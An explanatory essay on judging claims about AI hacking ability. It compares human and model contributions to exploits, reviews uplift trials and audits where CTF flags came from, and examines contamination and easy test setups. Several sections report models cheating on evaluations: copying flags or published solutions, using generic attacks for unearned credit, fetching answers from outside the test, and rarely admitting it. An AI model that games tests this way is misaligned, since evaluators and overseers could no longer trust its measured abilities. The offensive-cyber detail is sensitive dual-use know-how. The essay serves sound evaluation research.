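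Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, replied to this kind of criticism that the attacks were trivial but their orchestration was new, because the AI had largely driven it. That is a good answer to the complaint about off-the-shelf techniques. Anthropic said the attackers had relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, but a tool's age doesn't determine whether a person or an AI was operating it.

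Anthropic's account is a weaker answer to the complaint about evidence, because it doesn't make clear whether Claude or the attackers' software coordinated the attacks. In one passage, Claude breaks each attack into smaller tasks and assigns them to other copies of itself. In another, the attackers' software keeps track of the attack and moves it from phase to phase, while Claude carries out specific technical actions. The first description supports Wilkes, and the second is closer to Mitrokotsa's view. The attackers' code and the full logs might show which description is right, but Anthropic released neither. The account is reasonable evidence that Claude did most of the hands-on work, but it can't support a figure as exact as 80 to 90%.

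### A FreeBSD exploit in 44 prompts

The next case is easier to judge because the people involved published their prompts. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that Opus 4.6 had a success rate near 0% in Anthropic's tests when it had to write an exploit alone. A week earlier, *MAD Bugs* (2026), by the security research company Calif, had announced that Claude had written an exploit that gave a remote attacker full control of a machine running the FreeBSD operating system. Calif didn't say which Claude model it had used, but Carlini and colleagues mention that an independent company, almost certainly Calif, had exploited the same flaw with Opus 4.6 and human guidance.

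The work took about eight hours on 29 March. Claude was active for about four of them, and the person was away from the keyboard for much of the day. Claude produced two exploits, and both worked on the first attempt. Calif said Claude "wrote everything itself", which seems to be true of the code, but the 44 prompts show what the person contributed.

Many of the prompts required little skill. In several, the person told Claude to carry on, and most of the last third were requests for better documentation, a tidier program or another test. One was an instruction not to shut down a machine the team was using for something else. Other prompts were more useful. The person pointed out that FreeBSD lacked a common defence, so the job should be easy, and suggested an order for the stages. In two prompts, the person rejected approaches that would have worked only for someone who already had access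 to the machine, and in another, defined success. The person also told Claude to study how an earlier exploit for a different flaw handled one part of the attack. That prompt supplied an idea, and a beginner probably wouldn't have had the earlier exploit available.

The first prompt linked to FreeBSD's advisory, which had publicly described the flaw three days earlier, so Claude didn't have to search for the flaw. The advisory credited the discovery to Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, using Claude, and Carlini and colleagues later said that Mythos Preview had found it. Calif called its result the first remote exploit of an operating system's core "both discovered and exploited by an AI", but that description combines the work of two teams and probably two models.

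Calif's success is consistent with Anthropic's near-zero figure. The figure describes how often Opus 4.6 succeeded alone, while Calif reported one success with help, on a target it admitted was easier than a modern Linux system. Two months later, in the same study that priced the Windows exploits, Xiao and colleagues tested Opus 4.6 without a person steering it. Given the patches for 18 Firefox flaws and a harness Anthropic had prepared, it produced one working exploit, while Mythos Preview produced eight.

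It is unclear how much the person's help mattered. Carlini and colleagues wrote that success with Opus 4.6 had "required human guidance", but Calif's prompts show only that Claude received guidance, not that it needed it. Researchers could test this by giving Opus 4.6 the advisory and the same FreeBSD machine, running it many times without further prompts, and then repeating the runs with the earlier exploit included. Without such a test, Calif's report may overstate how independently the model worked, and Anthropic's comparison may understate it.

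Anthropic gave a stricter definition for its own FreeBSD exploit. Carlini and colleagues used "fully autonomously" to mean that no person took part in finding or exploiting the flaw after the initial request. They didn't claim this for some browser attacks, where Mythos Preview found the flaws and built the first exploit alone, and the team then worked with it to make the attack more severe. They don't say how long that took or what the people suggested.

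### How much expertise the user needs

An agent that needs a person's help may not need an expert's. Xiao and colleagues wrote that a lone operator could now turn a month of patches into working exploits in an afternoon with "no specialized expertise". Their experiment doesn't test that directly, because specialists had prepared the test machines, translated the Windows programs into a more readable form and built the system that checked the exploits. A beginner would have to find equivalents or get a model to make them.

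Anthropic engineers without security training got a working exploit overnight, which is better evidence. But Carlini and colleagues mention this only briefly and don't say how many engineers tried, how many failed or who had set up the software they used.

Otto, the CyberScoop reporter who found the WPIDE flaw in six hours, gave a much fuller account. Otto knew to avoid abandoned software, where a flaw would matter to nobody, and Linux, which thousands of researchers already examine. Google's Gemini Flash 3.8 suggested WordPress add-ons, particularly file-management tools. Otto thought this sensible because criminals had exploited similar software in larger attacks. The model therefore did much of the target selection, but Otto also used general industry knowledge that most beginners lack.

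The record of other help is less complete. Patchstack, which handles reports of WordPress flaws, confirmed the finding. *WPIDE ≤ 3.6.4* (Otto, 2026), a technical report written with help from the model GLM-5.3-Flash, is credited to Otto alone, though a credit line wouldn't reveal informal advice from a colleague. The report also shows that the flaw remained because the developers' fix for an earlier WPIDE weakness of the same type, made public in July 2026, didn't cover every page. Anyone who knew about the July flaw, whether a person or a model, would have had a good reason to look there.

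### Separating the person from the model

A controlled test would give the same tasks to a model alone, novices with the model, experts with the model and experts alone. The testers would assign people at random within each skill level, and give every group that used the model the same harness, starting information and budget. They would also log every prompt. The differences between the groups would then answer separate questions:

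| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Experts with the model and the model alone | What expert help adds |
| Novices with the model and the model alone | Whether a novice's steering helps or gets in the way |
| Experts with the model and experts alone | What the model adds to an expert's work |
| Experts with the model and novices with the model | How much expertise still matters |

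Suppose the model alone solves 50% of the tasks, novices with the model solve 50%, experts with the model solve 80% and experts alone solve 60%. The novices could then solve half the tasks with the model but would have added nothing to its performance, and an impressive result from an expert using the model would be a poor guide to what novices could achieve with it. Measuring how much the model helped the novices would require a fifth group, novices working without it.

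### Trials with people and agents

The trials published so far cover parts of this design. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful one, run at the research organisation RAND. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned the trial to measure "uplift", the improvement people get from using AI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three simulated attacks, each made up of a series of tasks. The researchers gave half of them access to AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

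Access to AI made little measurable difference to whether people completed a whole attack. On the easiest of the three attacks, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among more technical participants, but the estimated gains were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the two harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices benefited most on the first few questions, which suggests that the models helped them more with starting than with finishing.

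Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. These differences weren't significant either, and the comparison covers only people who succeeded, who may have differed between the groups. The models' safeguards also affected the results. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-ups. The trial is therefore a better guide to what people could do with public chatbots in late 2025 than to what the models could do without restrictions.

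Some of the same researchers then removed most of the human involvement. In April 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). The models solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in API costs altogether. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and intervened only to deal with frozen processes. In at least one case, a model used progress that another model had already made on the target.

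The results were much better than in the first trial, but the models were newer, and they could act directly instead of advising a person who had to carry out the advice. Either change could account for much of the improvement. Sperisen and colleagues concluded that anyone who could install Claude Code could now solve the challenges. That is plausible, given how little the prompts contained, but the researchers typed them, and a novice might not recognise a frozen process.

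The NeuroGrid competition gives larger numbers but has weaker controls. Hack The Box, a company that sells security training, ran it for 72 hours in November 2025, with 36 challenges. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that the analysis covered 958 human-only teams and 120 teams that used AI agents under human oversight. The AI-assisted teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams overall, but only 1.7 times among the top 5% of teams, according to Channel Insider's *Hack the Box*. Some of the weaker AI-assisted teams were 12.5% slower because their agents got stuck in loops and nobody intervened.

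This suggests that AI narrows the gap between strong and weak teams, and that people were still valuable for stopping bad runs in late 2025. But teams chose whether to bring agents, and those that did may have been more skilled or more motivated to begin with. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed a single novice who used an AI agent and compared the results with those of earlier contestants. With only one participant, the study can't separate the agent's contribution from the novice's own ability.

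Experts may add something that a success rate doesn't capture. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, the best human testers tended to explore further after finding a weakness, while an agent called ARTEMIS tended to report it and move on. On one device, ARTEMIS reported a lesser flaw and missed one that would have let an attacker run programs on it. A single sentence from a person telling it to keep looking might have made a large difference. However, the study compared agents with professionals, so it doesn't measure what the two could do together.

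Trials of this kind are slow, and models change during them. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about the difficulties of running them. The solutions they recorded include shared libraries of tasks and test software with fixed versions, which would make it easier to repeat a trial whenever a new model appeared.

CTF competitions show how quickly the human role can shrink. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) compares two years of a contest at BSidesSF, a security conference in San Francisco. In 2025, only the winning team came close to solving every challenge. In 2026, 16 teams solved them all, and the top ten had fully automated the process. Most challenges were solved within minutes of release. The top ten teams did almost no steering, but they had built the automation, and the organisers had chosen the targets.

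## Tracing where the solution came from

Even without human help, an agent may not have worked out the solution itself. It may have read the answer online, remembered it from training or found it in a file that the testers forgot to remove. CTF challenges are a good place to study this because every success ends with the agent submitting a flag.

### How a correct flag can appear

A CTF scorer compares the submitted string with the correct one and takes no account of what happened before. Very different solves therefore earn the same mark:

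| Source of the flag | What the record shows | What the solve is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Executed attack | The agent attacks the target, and the flag then appears in the target's output | The agent can carry out an attack of that kind |
| Derivation | The agent works out the flag in its reasoning, for example by decoding a message | The agent can solve that puzzle, though it attacked nothing |
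| Memory | The agent produces the flag without any work that could have led to it | The answer was probably in the model's training data |
| Lookup | The agent opens a page that contains the answer | The agent can search the web |
| Exposed flag | The flag turns up in a file or on the screen before any attack | The challenge has a fault |

Flag matching was more reliable when only people competed. Contestants don't normally publish solutions while a contest is running, so a team with the right flag has usually solved the challenge. Benchmarks reuse the same challenges years later, when solution write-ups are online. Testers also have to rebuild the challenges on their own machines, and they can accidentally leave a flag visible. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, discovered that agents had found an answer in a configuration file for Cybench, a widely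 used capture-the-flag benchmark. Its agents also often tried to guess Cybench flags, but never got one right.

Memory and lookup call for different precautions. Memory depends on contamination, which means that a test's problems or solutions were in the training data. Testers can avoid contamination by using challenges that appeared after the training data ended, but this doesn't prevent lookup. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that even a brand-new test is compromised once its answers are online and the agent can reach them. Willison (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that OpenAI models obtained a benchmark's answers from outside the test environment in July 2026.

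Tests without flags have a similar weakness. In CVE-Bench, an agent has to exploit a particular known flaw, and success is judged by an effect on the target, such as a server that stops responding. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, 2025) reports that in at least 4.8% of the logs from CAISI's version, a model got credit without using that flaw, by knocking the server offline with a generic attack.

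### The CTF-ABACUS audit

Finding out how often agents earn their flags requires reading the records of their attempts. Milner, Shao and colleagues did this in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (August 2026), using an auditing system called CTF-ABACUS. They gave 240 challenges from four public benchmarks to six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, making 1,435 attempts in total. All the models ran in a harness called D-CIPHER, which splits the work between a planner and several helpers that carry out the plan. An attempt failed if its API cost passed $3.

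CTF-ABACUS puts the agent's actions and the responses it got in chronological order. It labels each action with a stage of a penetration test, such as information gathering or exploitation. It then finds where the flag first appeared and whether it came from the target, an outside source or only the agent's reasoning. An AI judge looks for the first action that exploited the target. If the flag came from the target after that action, the solve is execution-backed. If it came from the target without any such action, the audit treats the flag as exposed.

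Two models from different companies, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, judged every record separately, and the main results use Claude's verdicts. Security researchers then reclassified a sample of 92 records without seeing the system's verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of its execution-backed verdicts and 86.7% of its exposed-flag verdicts. People also classified all 127 cases in which the flag had first appeared in the agent's reasoning, and found that the agent had derived the flag in 115 and remembered it in nine.

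The agents recovered 1,056 flags, in about three-quarters of their attempts. The published shares and totals imply this breakdown:

| Source of the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Executed attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| Derivation confirmed by people | 115 | 10.9% |
| Exposed flag | 151 | 14.3% |
| Memory or lookup | 17 | 1.6% |
| Leaked during the run, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

The last three rows make up the 16.2% of flags that Milner and colleagues call unsupported. Exposed flags outnumbered remembered and looked-up ones by almost nine to one. The usual problem in this audit was a challenge that gave its flag away, rather than a model that had seen the answers before, which is what people who distrust CTF results tend to suspect. Testers have to repair such challenges, because cutting off the internet or choosing a model with older training data won't hide the flags.

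Counting only execution-backed solves lowered the models' scores by 17.4 to 22.6%. These must be percentage points, because 27.1% of all recovered flags lost their credit, which is a larger relative drop than that range. The overall success rate fell from roughly 75% to 55%. This standard is strict because it gives no credit for derivations, even though decoding a message by reasoning is a valid way to solve some puzzles. If derivations still counted, the success rate would fall by about 12 points.

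The correction varied far more by benchmark than by model, averaging 11.4 points on CTFTiny and 29.8 on InterCode-CTF. Cybench had the lowest success rate of the four benchmarks but the largest share of unsupported flags, 31.0%, so even a hard benchmark can have many of them. Every model lost a similar amount, but the correction still changed their ranking. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.60, where 1 would mean no change.

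Removing a few bad challenges wouldn't solve the problem, because whether a flag counts as exposed depends partly on where the agent looks. At least one model recovered the flag in 196 challenges, and in 40.3% of those, some recoveries were execution-backed and others weren't. Only five challenges exposed their flags to all six models.

It is also hard to check a solve from a summary. Milner and colleagues built a simple detector that looked only at the command that first produced the flag. It raised an alarm for 28.2% of execution-backed solves and 29.0% of unsupported ones, so it could not tell them apart. A command that prints the readable text inside a program may be careful analysis, or it may just reveal a flag that someone left there. Readers face the same problem when a demonstration report shows only the agent's final step.

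### Limits of the audit

The human checks suggest that mistakes by the AI judges don't change the overall result. If the sample's disagreement rates held for every flag, about 50 of the 770 execution-backed solves would be doubtful, and about 20 of the 151 exposed flags might have been earned. The execution-backed share would fall to around 70%. But the sample was small, and a human reviewer can also misread a long record.

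A more serious limit is that CTF-ABACUS traces where the flag came from, but not where the agent got the idea for the attack. An agent could remember the steps in a solution write-up, carry them out against the target and receive the flag. The audit would classify that solve as execution-backed, because the agent did carry out the attack. The 17 cases of memory and lookup therefore count only copied flags, and the number of solves that benefited from a known solution could be much higher. The judges also had no official solutions to compare with, so an execution-backed solve may not have used the attack the challenge's designer intended.

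Some agents got the flag even though a broken challenge gave them nothing to attack. In one InterCode-CTF challenge, DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the program it was supposed to examine, so it remarked that the challenge was "well-known" and produced the flag from its reasoning. In a Cybench challenge, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target and found the organisers' published solution, which contained the flag. Because the tests were broken, these solves don't show whether the models had the hacking ability the challenges were meant to measure. Evaluators should repair the challenges and run them again.

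On very easy challenges, it can be unclear what counts as an honest solve. A beginner's puzzle may only require noticing text hidden in a file, so an agent that reads the text has done what the designer wanted. Milner and colleagues acknowledge that people can't always settle such cases either. InterCode-CTF draws on a contest for high-school students, so this ambiguity may explain part of its large correction.

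### Copying with a search tool

Agents in the CTF-ABACUS audit could reach the internet, but D-CIPHER doesn't normally include a search tool. Copying becomes much more common when an agent has one. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) added a search tool to D-CIPHER and ran it with three models on 180 challenges from contests held from 2017 to 2023. The success rate rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, or from 68 solves to 130 across the three models.

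The logs contained 71 attempts at copying. The agent took the flag from an outside source in 63 of them and used a solution write-up in the other eight. One flag came from the benchmark's own software package, which gave access to every answer. Copying could account for all 62 extra solves, although the agent might have solved some of those challenges without it.

The experiment is a poor guide to how often an agent would copy on its own initiative, because the prompt told the agent to start with a web search, and a sample plan in one version suggested looking for "techniques and solutions".

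*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without pushing them in this way. The researchers, from the security firm Dreadnode, gave 22 newer models search tools and 23 Cybench challenges, with no instruction about cheating. The models passed 210 times, and the researchers found signs of cheating in 78 of those passes (37.1%). All but one model cheated at least once. In the worst case, GPT-5.4 passed ten challenges but only two without signs of cheating, which the researchers describe as a fivefold inflation of its score.

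CAISI had found far less copying in 2025. Hamin and Edelman found it in at least 0.3% of Cybench logs, and only o3 and GPT-5 had solved challenges that way. Newer models and better tools probably explain part of the increase, but the definition also affects the count. Kouremetis and colleagues counted any search that named the contest or the challenge, whether or not it led to a solution. They would have marked a pass as cheated even if the model's search found nothing and it then solved the challenge without copying.

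The second half of their experiment suggests that the models often didn't need to cheat. When a stern prompt prohibited copying, clean solves rose from 132 to 174, while total passes fell only from 210 to 185. GPT-5.4's clean solves rose from two to seven under this prompt and to nine under a milder one. The original 210 passes overstated ability by about 20% if the 174 clean solves are the measure, and by almost 60% if the 132 from the first round are. Each model tried each challenge only once per prompt, so small differences for a single model may be due to chance.

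Even the clean solves may have relied partly on memorized solutions. The challenges came from contests held from 2022 to 2024, and the researchers checked for searches and for flags taken from the test machine, but not for memorized solutions.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found similar behaviour in its own cyber tests. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* (2026) gives a figure of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These are attempts, many of which fail. AISI says that its staff read the records before it publishes any capability result, and that to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has affected those results. Asking the models would not be enough, because when AISI questioned them about their attempts,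 they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

### When searching is fair

Searching the web is a normal part of security work, and Lee and colleagues point out that human contestants often begin by looking up relevant techniques. In CAISI's tests, agents used the internet mostly to install software. They also read documentation and consulted a public database of factorised numbers, which is useful in cryptography puzzles. An agent without internet access can't copy a solution from the web, but it may also perform worse than it would in real use.

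CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025) describes a compromise for cyber tests, in which agents can install software and visit approved sites. CAISI also rewrote its rules for CVE-Bench. The old prompt banned looking up more details about the flaw, which CAISI decided was too broad because a human researcher would often download and examine the program's source code. The new prompt allows that but prohibits looking up detailed analyses of the flaw or code that exploits it. Kouremetis and colleagues similarly let an agent read about a general technique but not search for the challenge by name.

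Whether a search is fair depends on what the demonstration is supposed to prove. CAISI's test is whether the information would be available in the real situation the evaluation imitates. The invented firm's agent broke into an invoicing program after a student had described the flaw online. The search was fair if the firm is claiming that criminals could use such an agent against customers who haven't updated their software, because criminals can read the student's post too. But if the firm claims its agent discovered the flaw, the search undermines that claim unless the record shows that the agent never opened the post.

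*The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about human contests. It argues that players can't settle whether AI assistance is cheating until the organisers say what the contest is for. AI help makes sense if the aim is to find the flag first, but it defeats the purpose of a contest meant to develop and certify human skill.

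### Old challenges and live contests

An agent in a live contest can search freely because there is normally no solution to find, and the model can't have memorised the answers. Lee and colleagues therefore entered agents in five online contests in July and August 2025 and compared the results with those on the 180 older challenges. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each in two harnesses, with up to three attempts per challenge and about $3 per attempt. The average success rate was 14.4% on the old challenges and 6.3% in the live contests, and all six combinations of model and harness did better on the old challenges.

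Contamination would produce this result, but the live challenges may simply have been harder. Lee and colleagues checked this using the weights that CTFtime, a contest-tracking website, gives each event based on who took part, how they placed and how the community voted. The old contests had an average weight of 31.64 and the live ones 39.64, so the live contests were probably somewhat harder, though the ranges overlap. Two of the five live contests, with weights of 55 and 69.35, raised the live average. The other three were all below 25, less than the old average, so a comparison using only those three would be a fairer test. Even then, a weight describes a whole contest, not the individual challenges in it. Lee and colleagues call their analysis suggestive rather than conclusive.

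Lee and colleagues also tried to measure the effect of memory directly. They told two of the models, "Do not use any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment", and asked them to rely on their own reasoning. Solves on the old challenges fell from 49 out of 360 (13.6%) to 35 (9.7%). Lee and colleagues think much of the original success probably came from recalling or reconstructing known solutions.

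Part of the fall in solves may have come from suppressing legitimate knowledge, because a model could take "any pre-trained knowledge" to include ordinary facts about cryptography, which an honest solver needs. A model also can't forget something because a prompt tells it to, so some of the remaining 35 solves may still have relied on memory. The wording seems to matter, since the prompts in *Every Model Cheats* prohibited searching for answers but not using knowledge, and clean solves went up. The fall is also small enough to be partly luck. A simple test that treats the two sets of results as independent gives a p-value of about 0.10, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten.

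The study's models were already old when it appeared in May 2026, and its live score is badly out of date. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) ran agents based on newer Claude models on 17 previously unreleased challenges written for a university contest. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have put it second among the human teams. Points and success rates aren't directly comparable, but an agent limited to old solutions could not have done so well. At the Insomni'hack contest, the winning team used AI and solved 27 of 30 challenges, according to Macaulay and colleagues. One of the three it missed required contestants to trick the organisers in person, and another was a video game on a physical console.

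A model can't solve a new challenge by copying the flag, but it seldom needs a completely new idea. Macaulay and colleagues say that easy and medium cryptography challenges mostly rely on well-known attacks, which models are good at recognising and adapting. This is a real skill that human experts also depend on. In web hacking, the challenges that AI still fails tend to be those with no published precedent, and Macaulay and colleagues expect each kind to get easier once someone publishes a solution. So contamination may help a model with later challenges of the same type, even ones it has never seen.

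### CyberGym's contamination check

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) assembled 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 real software projects and found little sign of contamination. The agent receives a short description of a flaw and the code from before the repair, and has to write an input that crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one.

Wang and colleagues divided the vulnerabilities by date. If a model had memorised useful material, it should do better on flaws disclosed before the end of its training data than on later ones. They tested this for the four models that had more than 50 later flaws:

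| Model | Success on earlier flaws | Success on later flaws | p-value (Fisher's exact test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) | 0.13 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) | 0.86 |
| o4-mini | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) | 0.77 |

Three of the four models did slightly better on the later flaws, and none of the differences was statistically significant. This is evidence against a large effect, but the later groups are too small to rule out a moderate one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 11 successes out of 88 are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 21%. At the low end, its success rate would be two-fifths lower than on the earlier flaws. GPT-4.1's rate did fall by about that much, and it is one of the models that did much worse in live contests than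 on old challenges.

Memory also helps less on CyberGym because of how the task is designed. An agent that remembers a CTF flag can simply submit it, but CyberGym runs the agent's input, so a vague memory of the flaw isn't enough. Public reports often describe a flaw without including a working input. The agents also received a description at the start, so remembering a similar one from training would have added little. The result is therefore compatible with *CTFusion*, and it suggests that contamination inflates scores less when a task tests whether an answer works than when it only compares the answer with a stored one.

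In one part of the study, which removed the descriptions, GPT-4.1 triggered the target flaw in only 3.5% of cases overall. It triggered five of the 142 flaws disclosed after its training data ended, which is also 3.5%. This comparison is a more direct test of memory and shows no advantage for older flaws, though five successes are too few to support a firm conclusion. Wang and colleagues also argue that the low success rates of all the models are evidence against memorisation. That argument only works for models that score badly, so it doesn't apply to the stronger models that came later.

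### What zero-days rule out

Carlini and colleagues turned to zero-days because a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody had found. Contamination alone can't explain results like the 34 zero-days that Wang and colleagues confirmed while building and extending CyberGym or, on a much larger scale, the 948 Linux flaws that OpenAI reported.

A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. Someone else may have described it in a forum post or an unanswered bug report, and an agent with web access could have read it there. Readers can safely conclude that the agent discovered the flaw itself only if someone has searched for earlier public descriptions and found none, or if the agent had no internet access and its training data ended before any such description appeared.

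Some flaws, such as the WPIDE vulnerability that Otto found, are new but closely resemble old ones. Human researchers routinely search for variations on known mistakes, so finding one is a real achievement. But it is weaker evidence that the agent could find a flaw unlike any known one.

An agent can also find a zero-day without choosing where to look. Nine of the 34 zero-days in the CyberGym study came from failed attempts to reproduce older flaws. The agents had received a description of a known flaw in the same program, and their inputs happened to trigger a different one that was still in the latest version. The other 25 came from a search in which GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 received only the code of 431 projects and an instruction to find vulnerabilities. Those 25 are better evidence that a model can find a new flaw without being told about another one in the same program.

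## Checking the target and the information supplied

An agent that exploits a flaw it has read about skips the work of finding it. Supplied information is the material an agent receives at the start, such as a description of the flaw, a patch or the faulty code. It can turn near-certain failure into near-certain success.

### GPT-4 and 15 known flaws

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested AI agents on 15 known vulnerabilities in open-source websites, Python packages and other software. The researchers rebuilt the flawed versions on test machines and gave an agent running OpenAI's GPT-4 a terminal, a web browser, a search tool and the public description of each flaw. The agent exploited 13 of the 15 (87%). GPT-3.5 and eight open-source models exploited none.

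Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited one flaw, and its success rate fell to 7%. The success rates with and without descriptions both count a flaw as exploited if any of five attempts worked. With the descriptions, 40% of individual attempts succeeded.

Fang and colleagues concluded that the agent was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them, but the descriptions seem to have helped with exploitation too. Without them, the agent identified the right flaw in five cases but exploited only one of them.

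The cost per exploit also depended on the descriptions. The researchers calculated it as $8.80, based on $3.52 a run and a 40% success rate, compared with an estimated $25 for a human expert. If they also ran the agent five times on each flaw without descriptions, at the same price per run, those 75 runs would have cost $264. Between one and five succeeded, so each success would have cost between $53 and $264. An expert would also need longer without a description, but the claim that the agent was cheaper applies only to attacks that start with a description.

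Fang and colleagues give both success rates in their abstract, but some later accounts are less clear. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) repeats the 87% figure without mentioning the descriptions, and classifies the attacker's knowledge as "black-box".

Models have improved a lot since then. On CyberGym, which also supplies a description of each flaw, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced about 12% of the flaws in 2025. Anthropic reported 67% for Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview, with one attempt at each task, in the system card (a document of test results) released with Mythos Preview.

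The newer models can also work without a description. Carlini and colleagues ran three Claude models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source projects and graded the worst crash on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached the third level once and no higher. Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched targets, or about one for every 700 runs. That rate isn't directly comparable to the 83% on CyberGym, because every CyberGym task contains a flaw and many of the 7,000 entry points may not lead to one.

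### Four questions about the target

The invented firm's agent broke into an invoicing program. The same headline would be true of tests that differ greatly in difficulty:

| Question | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Is the software current? | An old release with known flaws | The release that careful customers run today |
| Are its defences on? | The login page is disabled and nobody is watching | The login page works and a security team responds |
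| Is the flaw already known? | A student has described it online | Nobody has reported it |
| Does the agent know where to look? | It receives the one faulty file | It receives all 3,000 files |

Some of the easier conditions are realistic. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview wrote its exploits for known Linux flaws from each flaw's CVE identifier (its number in a public catalogue) and a reference to the code change that fixed it. Criminals can look up both, so this is a fair test of the danger to anyone who hasn't installed the fix. But a criminal can't disable a customer's login page, and won't receive the one faulty file unless something has already found it.

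A short identifier can also lead an agent to recall published material about an exploit. Carlini and colleagues mention in a footnote that in a few of the Linux cases, Mythos Preview referred to published walkthroughs of the exploit. The agent received only a few characters of text, but it had already seen the walkthroughs in training.

### The Firefox 147 test

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had written 181 working exploits for flaws in version 147 of the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had written two in several hundred attempts. These counts alone do not show that the new model can break into Firefox almost at will, though a reader could easily take them that way.

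Mozilla had repaired all the flaws in Firefox 148 before Anthropic turned them into a test. According to the system card, each model received 50 categories of crash that Opus 4.6 had already found, along with inputs that caused them. It made five attempts per category, 250 in all, and was told to start from that category each time. To succeed, it had to read a secret and copy it to another folder, which a web page's code can't normally do.

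The target was Firefox's JavaScript engine, the component that runs the code in web pages, rather than the complete browser. Anthropic ran the engine inside a program imitating the part of Firefox that handles a page. Carlini and colleagues state in a footnote that this setup lacked the browser's process sandbox and "other defense-in-depth mitigations". The sandbox limits what a compromised part of the browser can do to the rest of the computer, so an attacker who has taken over the engine normally needs another flaw to escape the sandbox. Anthropic doesn't name the other missing defences.

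The test was therefore on the easier side of all four questions. The software was out of date, important defences were missing, the flaws were known and the model started from crashes that someone else had found. The model still had to choose a promising crash and turn it into an exploit, which is hard. The result is good evidence that Mythos Preview is far better than Opus 4.6 at choosing and exploiting crashes, but poor evidence of how often it could take over a fully updated Firefox. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* adds that Anthropic designed and ran the test and nobody has independently replicated it.

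Carlini and colleagues also describe an exploit in which Mythos Preview chained four flaws in a web browser and escaped its sandboxes. This is better evidence that the model can overcome a browser's defences, but they give no success rate for such attempts.

### Repeated successes on the same flaws

The 181 successes did not involve 181 flaws, or even 50. Anthropic found that almost every successful run relied on the same two, even when the model had started from a different category of crash. It then repeated the test without the crashes from those two flaws. *Section 3*, an unofficial summary of the card's cyber chapter, transcribes the results from its charts. For Mythos Preview, they were:

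| Outcome | All crashes | Two flaws removed |
|---|---|---|
| Full code execution (the exploit worked) | 72.4% | 4.4% |
| Partial control | 11.6% | 80.8% |
| No progress | 16.0% | 14.8% |

If the second test also had 250 trials, the number of working exploits from Mythos Preview fell from 181 to 11. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably. Mythos Preview therefore produced about 90 times as many working exploits as Opus 4.6 but exploited only four times as many flaws.

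Repeated successes on one flaw are not independent evidence about other flaws, because the trials share whatever made that flaw easy. Treating the 250 trials as independent would give the 72.4% success rate a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 78%. That interval describes how often Mythos Preview would succeed again with the same collection of crashes. The success rate for a different collection could fall far outside it, as the 4.4% result shows.

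Statisticians have a standard correction for this problem. If a test has n trials in equal groups of m, and the results within a group have a correlation of ρ, then:

effective number of independent trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose a test runs 25 trials on each of ten flaws, and the results for the same flaw have a correlation of 0.5. The 250 trials then provide about as much information about flaws in general as 19 independent trials. If every trial on a flaw gave the same result, the correlation would be 1 and the 250 trials would provide only as much information as ten independent trials.

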